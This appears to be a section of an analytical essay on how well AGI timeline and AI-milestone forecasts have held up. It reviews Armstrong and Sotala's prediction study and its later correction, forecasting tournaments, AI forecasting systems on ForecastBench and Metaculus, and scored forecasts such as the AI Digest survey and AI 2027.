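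Experts can improve the conditions they forecast under by splitting the question into parts, practising on related questions that settle soon, or building a model to produce the forecast. Using a model often works better than asking the expert directly. Armstrong and Sotala found that some predictors used methods like these, but a surprising number relied on their feelings. The third premise, that nobody has had feedback on the arrival of AGI, is true, but forecasters can get feedback on closely related questions. Judging how much this practice helps predict the arrival date requires evidence about long-range forecasts.

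### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also examined past predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when a machine would match human thinking.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

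- If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If a source reported several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If someone dated only a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

Some predictions were worded ambiguously, so Armstrong had to guess which year they meant. "Within thirty years", written in 1980, could be a range with a midpoint of 1995 or a deadline of 2010. "During this century", written in 2000, could mean 2050 or 2100. Such choices can create patterns, because everyone who wrote "within forty years" would count as predicting AI in 20 years if Armstrong read the phrase as a range.

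The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well, since at most a few of the dates could be close to the truth.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose. One is the Maes–Garreau law, named by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine in 2007, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected date of death. About 17% would do so by chance if gaps of up to thirty years in either direction were equally common, so the law has almost no support in these data. The test doesn't address the weaker claim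 that people tend to expect AI at some point before they die.

The other explanation is that people always predict AI to be 15 to 25 years away. That is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but far enough away that the predictor may have retired before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

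A cluster of forecasts at about 20 years could come from bias, but, as with the Metaculus medians, it could also come from forecasters who see the same chance of arrival every year. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts accepts that there is weak evidence of a tendency to say about 20 years but sees little evidence that a bias causes it.

The samples were also too small to show that the groups were alike. The difference between 34% and 39% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a real gap of 15 points. The comparison with failed predictions is even weaker, because in a group of 15 each prediction shifts the percentage by nearly seven points.

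### The misread column

The comparison between experts and laypeople had a more basic fault. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, working with the same data, could find no column that recorded who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) gives a probable explanation. The spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with answers such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala appear to have read "expert authority" as "this person is an expert". Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, which matches the sizes of their two groups. Sotala suggested the same explanation, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding came from an error.

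"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond intuition and laypeople who relied on what experts said. The other group mixed laypeople with experts who had offered a model or an argument. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. The "experts" included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article that quoted Minsky, while the "non-experts" included the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

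The study made only a rough comparison between predictions that cited reasons and predictions that did not. Grace suspects that people mention their reasons more or less at random. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly changes whether or not he mentions computer hardware that day, so it is not surprising that the two groups had similar results.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the predictors did for a living, and Grace published his figures:

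| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions no longer look alike. Researchers working on AGI were four times as likely as the "others" to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, and half of the "others" put it more than 75 years away. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they don't support the claim that experts and laypeople predict the same dates. They also don't show that the experts are more accurate, since both groups could be wrong.

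The results that didn't use the faulty column still stand. The predictions still disagree by many decades, and the Maes–Garreau law still fails its test. The 20-year cluster is still there, but weaker. Armstrong saw it in every group except the "others", but the 36% in his new table fall between 10 and 25 years, while the original study found the same share, 34 of 95, between 16 and 25 years. The two versions of the data may differ, however.

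The psychological argument also still holds, because it concerns the task and doesn't use the database. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh again called expert judgement on AI dates poor in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), published before the correction, and they may be right. But AI Impacts points out that wide disagreement is evidence only against individual predictions. If experts' dates cover a century, most of them must be wrong by decades, but the whole spread could still be a good guide to the uncertainty.

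Sarma and colleagues quote the mistaken finding, which had already been corrected, in their 2026 RAND review. The quotation appears in a passage on why nobody can yet check the calibration of AGI forecasts, and they cite the study again to support a low rating for predictions of specific years. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that people checked the facts, but neither the models nor the checkers caught the error. Their general complaint about missing track records doesn't depend on the quotation, but readers may wrongly conclude that knowledge of AI makes no difference to the dates people give.

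### Optimists and early dates

Some of the differences in Armstrong's new table could come from who enters the field. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. A prediction of AI in 15 years also makes a better article than one of AI in 150 years.

Together, these two effects can be strong. Suppose 100 students expect AGI in 2040 and another 100 expect it in 2080. If 30 of those who expect 2040 become AI researchers but only 10 of those who expect 2080 do, three-quarters of the field will expect AGI in 2040. If half of the researchers who expect 2040 then publish their prediction, but only one in ten of those who expect 2080 do, readers will see 15 predictions of 2040 and one of 2080, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

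In 2015, AI Impacts guessed that published statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do, because surveys also reach people who would not volunteer a date. It estimated that asking a group selected for optimism shifts the date by around two decades. These estimates are rough, but effects of this size matter when forecasters argue about whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s or the 2050s.

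Adding twenty years to every expert's date to correct for selection would still be a mistake. It assumes that the people who stayed out of the field were right, when they may have stayed out because they knew less about it. As with the Anthropic staff, the early dates of AGI researchers could reflect either selection or better knowledge. Only outcomes can show which, and recent ones don't suggest that experts are too optimistic, since Todd found that AI experts had also underestimated recent progress.

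### Forecasts ten years ahead and longer

The best evidence on forecasting skill comes from politics and economics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later identified superforecasters, began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s and waited to see which came true. He published the results in 2005, and Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, summarises them as showing that specialists were barely more accurate than random guessing. Later forecasting tournaments showed that some people do much better, but mostly on questions that settle within about a year.

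Larger studies have not filled the gap. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently too high or too low. The questions looked hours to years ahead, and an overall average can hide errors on the longest ones. If 1% of the questions looked several years ahead and their forecasts were 20 percentage points too high, they would shift the overall average by only 0.2 points.

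Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) tested much longer forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would spread or national borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both kinds of change are rare in any one country. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the time range grew.

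That result is encouraging for long-range forecasting because it shows that expert knowledge can still help many years ahead, but it is less encouraging for AGI. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and AI moves quickly. The study also covered many countries, so the forecasters had many separate outcomes to get right or wrong. The result suggests checking whether experts beat generalists on AI questions a year or two ahead before trusting them on distant ones.

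Few older long-range forecasts provide usable evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and learned little from them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, as Armstrong found with "within thirty years". Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody could measure their calibration. Most collections also lacked a simple baseline for comparison.

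People rarely wrote down long-range forecasts in a form that anyone could score, so the record doesn't show that long-range forecasting is impossible. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, describes excellent forecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Sarma and colleagues add that someone may be well calibrated on whether AI will pass a given test score by a given year and still be badly calibrated on AGI.

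### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can practise on far more questions than any person, and by late 2026 the best of them forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. Most are standard language models with extra software for research. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

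ForecastBench, a continuing test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares such systems with superforecasters. Harford reports scores on its accuracy index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50:

| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
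| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The right-hand column follows from Harford's explanation of the scores. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that did not, which would make the penalty on each question (1 − 0.689)², or about 0.097. Standard language models without special preparation score a little over 61.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that its test could not distinguish the superforecasters' accuracy from that of Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). High p-values mean that the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but they may also be consistent with a modest gap. The two groups also answered different questions, the superforecasters in 2024 and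 the AI systems later. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

The timing of the result was a small success for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend in scores from late 2025, when superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. It projected that AI would catch up in June 2026 on questions drawn from data series, such as exchange rates, and in August on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems did so in May and July, about a month earlier than projected in each case. The paper was predicting a test score less than a year ahead, which has the best conditions for forecasting of any task in the earlier table.

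Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The people in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives them the current price for some questions, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

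An analysis by Dominus (2026) supports the concern about copying. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 had done worse than the market price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would seem better than the market at the usual 5% level even if all 527 were exactly as good as it. However, the superforecasters did not clearly beat the price either, so the result is stronger evidence that markets are hard to beat than that AI has a particular weakness.

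Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which its professional forecasters and AI systems (which it calls bots) answer the same questions in the same months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of bots against a team of professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Were professionals clearly ahead? |
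|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The latest gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). The professionals still have some advantage as individuals, since four of the ten finished above every bot. The bot team also included only the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 would have scored −12.1.

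Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that lasts a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring of 2026 people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, partway through the summer contest, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Such contests involve a lot of luck, and the same names seldom stay on top. Only two of the ten leading people from the spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

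It is still unclear whether AI will become better than people at forecasting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that superhuman AI is near, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The results so far fit that prediction, but they would also fit if AI were still improving and had only just reached the human level.

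### Conditional and distant questions

All this evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring comparison, for instance, concerned events between January and May 2026. AGI forecasts concern events years away, and many, like the LEAP median, are conditional.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the only test so far of AI systems on conditional questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the systems, tested about a year earlier, did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The systems have improved since, and the institute is preparing a new test, but the researchers Alexander consulted still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters.

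Policymakers usually want a forecast of what an action would cause, which is harder still. Alexander's example is whether the economy would do worse if the Democrats won an election. A bad economy might help them win and then continue, so a forecaster could rightly expect bad times after a Democratic victory without thinking the victory would cause them. Forecasting whether export controls on chips would delay AGI has the same problem, because governments may impose controls when they already believe AGI is close.

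Nobody can rerun an election to check a forecast, so the institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to see the whole range of outcomes. This could also give quick feedback on forecasts centuries ahead in game time. But the rules of *Freeciv* never change, so success there would show less about a world in which new technologies keep appearing.

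For distant questions about the real world, the only evidence is examples of forecasters agreeing. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring about the method, but all three could have relied on the same published information, and the answer will not be known until 2040. The two systems also put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and co-wrote *AI 2027*, disliked this answer and decided that AI forecasters were probably not reliable on such questions. He conceded that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they challenged his views.

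AI systems' forecasting skill may weaken on AGI in particular. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage over people is its capacity for research, which lets it base almost every part of a forecast on detailed analysis and on how often similar things have happened before. For example, an AI system can look up every past interest rate decision, or read election results in Amharic. AGI has no past arrivals to look up, so the system has to choose comparable cases by judgement, as Davidson did for his baselines.

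Early signs suggest that forecasters do poorly on AI questions. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical challenges that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. This miss alone proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck.

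## How forecasts of AI milestones have scored

Enough forecasts of AI milestones can now be checked to test the sceptic's fourth premise, that no method has done better than simple guessing. The premise is false for test scores a year ahead, where one large group's median forecasts were much closer to the actual scores than a forecast of no change. It is more plausible over longer periods. Researchers who gave dates in 2016 were barely more accurate than a constant probability, and most groups that have made forecasts since 2022 expected too little progress.

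### Thirty-two tasks, asked in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at the video game *StarCraft*. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what laboratories had publicly shown by February 2023. A task counted as feasible in the survey if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, so he used the forecasts for a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. The researchers' answers implied that about nine of the tasks would be done, and laboratories had done 10.

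For each task, the researchers had named the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore rounded down to the nearest of these figures, so a task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%. His table of answers then gives these penalties:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Tasks done | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
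| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.2125, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But laboratories had done 31% of the tasks, and a person who answered 31% every time would have scored 0.215, so the researchers did only about 1% better than that baseline. The 31% was known only afterward, so the researchers deserve some credit for getting the total nearly right, but the differences between their answers for individual tasks barely improved the score.

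Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference. Drawing straight lines between each task's three points instead gives an average probability of 29% and a Brier score of 0.216.

Judgements about which tasks AI had done matter more. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list and counted an eleventh success, writing a high-school history essay. If Levermore had agreed, the researchers would have scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for a constant forecast of 34%. He was 90% confident that the true number of successes was between 7 and 15.

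After rounding, the average forecast probability was 30% for the tasks that laboratories had done and 17% for the others. Levermore checked this by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks once. His shuffled version scored 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts, so the researchers may have known something about which tasks would come first, but chance could also explain the result.

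Levermore also tried making every forecast date later or earlier. Multiplying the waits by 1.5 raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both), and dividing them by 1.5 raised it to 0.29. Both scores are worse, which suggests that the researchers had the overall speed about right. The margin is smaller under the rule in his notes, which counts every probability below 10% as 10%. The scores in the table are then 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones.

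For 15 of the tasks, the median answer was exactly ten years, a period that ended in 2026. Levermore had judged six of them feasible by February 2023, including transcribing speech as well as a person and writing simple programs in Python. The other nine included running a 5-kilometre race faster than a person, assembling any Lego set and writing a Top 40 song. If the medians were well calibrated, seven or eight of the 15 tasks would become feasible within the ten years, so two more successes would make this group look well calibrated.

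AI Impacts put the same questions to researchers again in the summer of 2022, and their forecasts did much worse. Alexander, writing a year later, lists nine tasks that AI had done by then. All nine came before the 2022 medians, and eight came before the dates by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance. Grading a survey after one year mostly turns up forecasts that were too late, because those that were too early can't yet be shown wrong. But that can't fully explain the result, because if the 10% dates had been calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have come before them.

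Some forecasts gave future dates for tasks AI could already do. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading players in 2019, yet the median forecast for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and judges decided that it could do five more of the tasks, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away. The order in which researchers expected AI to do the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

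Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. The evidence partly supports him, because the typical median date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, half as far as it would have moved if the waits had stayed the same. For answering factual questions better than an expert, the median wait was five years in 2016 and four and a half in 2022. AI managed this in 2022, so the 2016 forecast was off by one year and the 2022 forecast by more than four, even though the waits were nearly the same. The good total score in 2016 probably depended a lot on when AI Impacts happened to run the survey.

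### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Superforecasters have the practice in forecasting that most surveyed researchers lack, but it has not reliably helped them with AI. The best comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest on threats to humanity. It collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of its 172 questions had settled by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the chances that the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve:

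| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these four results unlikely, but the experts typically gave them nearly three times the probability that the other group did, an advantage of 1.5 bits per question on the logarithmic score. All four results came from the same few years of progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

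The climate questions weaken the case that the experts did better on AI because they knew more. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. People may expect fast progress in whatever technology they work on, in which case the AI experts did well because AI progress sped up.

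Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

However, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of forecasting no change or continuing the current trend. This supports the sceptic, but the choice of questions favoured these rules. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Forecasting no change does well on such questions but badly on AI test scores, which were rising fast.

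The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend.

The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whose long-run views to trust, so they compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with the risks that person gave for 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, which means that accurate forecasters did not share a long-run view that others could adopt. This leaves open whether skill at short-run questions helps with long-run ones, because nobody knows yet which long-run views are right. The next questions to settle, in 2030, include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

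In other contests, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a forecasting contest on AI test scores. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. Forecasters also underestimated the scores in a follow-up contest for 2023, but AI experts were further off.

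Superforecasters also gave the earliest date in LEAP's question about ForecastBench, the test on which AI systems compete with them. In that survey, published in February 2026 and discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median year for AI to beat the superforecasters' score was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. A straight-line projection has done better than all three groups so far. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI scores to a tie in late 2026, and the probable tie came in July of that year. The survey's later dates could still be right, because they are for AI beating the superforecasters, which is harder than tying with them.

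Forecasters have clearly beaten one weaker rule, Laplace's rule of succession, which bases its forecasts on past frequency. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI, in which the site's forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points over all the questions and by 0.88 on AI. The advantage may have been smaller on AI because those questions were harder, or because Metaculus users know less about AI than about other subjects.

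### Test scores and revenue a year ahead

Forecasts of AI have done best on test scores a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the end of that year, and 421 of them answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, worked with the survey's organisers to compare the median answers with the results. The right-hand columns below show how far the median forecast missed, and how far a person would have missed by assuming no change:

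| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Miss of the median | Miss of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
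| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five tests and on revenue. This is evidence that the forecasters did better than the sceptic's version of guessing, which assumes no change. It doesn't show that they did better than the stronger rule of extending the trend line, because nobody has published that comparison for all seven measures.

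The forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because it combined two opposite errors. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best known score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. On Cybench, some participants ignored the existing trend, and some expected companies to withhold high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

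Participants could also add ranges that they were 80% sure contained the result. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five tests contained the result, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. These figures are weaker evidence of calibration than they appear, because everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes. They do suggest that people understood how uncertain the test results were but underestimated how much revenue could change.

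Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on August 2024 data for OpenAI. The three companies' rate at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the right starting figure would have given a forecast that was far too low, at $19.2 billion.

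The participants were an unusual group. They came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. That may have helped. In the late summer of 2025, Todd joined the LEAP panel, whose first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, yet it was lower than the AI Digest group's median for the end of 2025, a year earlier. Todd compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026:

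| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability, in human working time | Most of the panel | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
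| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was also well above the panel's average. He did better on task length, predicting six hours by the end of 2026.

He gives two reasons for the misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated gains as a fixed number of percentage points. When a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, an equivalent gain from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

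Reviewing forecasts for December in October creates the same bias as scoring only settled questions, because forecasts that were too high can't yet be shown to be wrong. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found 35 events on Metaculus that had settled before their scheduled date. They made up only 1.7% of the sample, but including them visibly changed the site's calibration curve. Todd's own forecast that revenue would be $225 billion at the end of 2026 may still turn out to be too high. The bias can't explain the test scores, however, because AI passed the FrontierMath score he forecast a full year before the deadline.

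Forecasts of AI's effects outside AI companies erred in both directions. The AI Digest group expected public concern to quadruple, but it rose by about 40%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which it did. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. People who expected fast progress on tests and a slow response from the wider economy therefore have the best record so far, though nearly everyone underestimated AI companies' revenue.

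### Mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave AI a 10% chance by 2026 of proving new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and their median year was 2066. In 2022 the median was 2037. AI reached this level by 2026, and Todd notes that it had solved hundreds of open problems by October.

Forecasts made much closer to the event were also poor. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Problems. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Problems, the one on the equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In November, a proof made with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis, 28 years before the median forecast.

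LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked a similar question of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. Its criterion was slightly easier to meet, because AI only had to help substantially with a solution. The experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups answered similarly. Todd, who knew the field well, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

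A median that misses by 28 years may be nearly the same mistake as a forecast of 10%, although it sounds far worse. Someone with a median of 2054 could also have given a 10% chance by 2027, and would then lose as many points on the 2027 question as LEAP's experts. One event at 10% does not show that forecasters were badly calibrated, but it adds to a run of misses in the same direction that includes the Olympiad result in 2025.

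Todd says he was wrong because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. That was a reasonable worry about what tests measure, but it turned out to be wrong in mathematics. Few people predicted the breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called his prediction "pure fantasy".

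### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is one of the few forecasts that predicted more progress than occurred. The scenario gives monthly figures for many quantities, so its authors can compare the pace of real progress with the pace it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a change that takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 in reality. They averaged the predictions within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, then combined the category averages. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, but they consider this less informative.

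The categories differed a lot:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so it rose only about a fifth as much as the scenario described. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario and was far ahead by September 2026.

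The grade for the length of coding tasks depends on which curve progress is compared with, because the published graph contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the model should have produced. Readers in April 2025 could see only the mistaken curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, while 1.04 is more relevant to whether the model works.

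*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise reflects faster progress, but some may come from leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which include the large miss on SWE-bench. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but it makes the two estimates hard to compare. The worst remaining error was about how much public attention AI would get, which the AI Digest group also forecast badly. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead see no sign of this.

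The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own work, and they chose both the measures and the way to combine them. However, each time they reported that progress was below 100% of the scenario's pace. The scenario showed their most likely path, but their median dates were later, so they roughly expected progress to be somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

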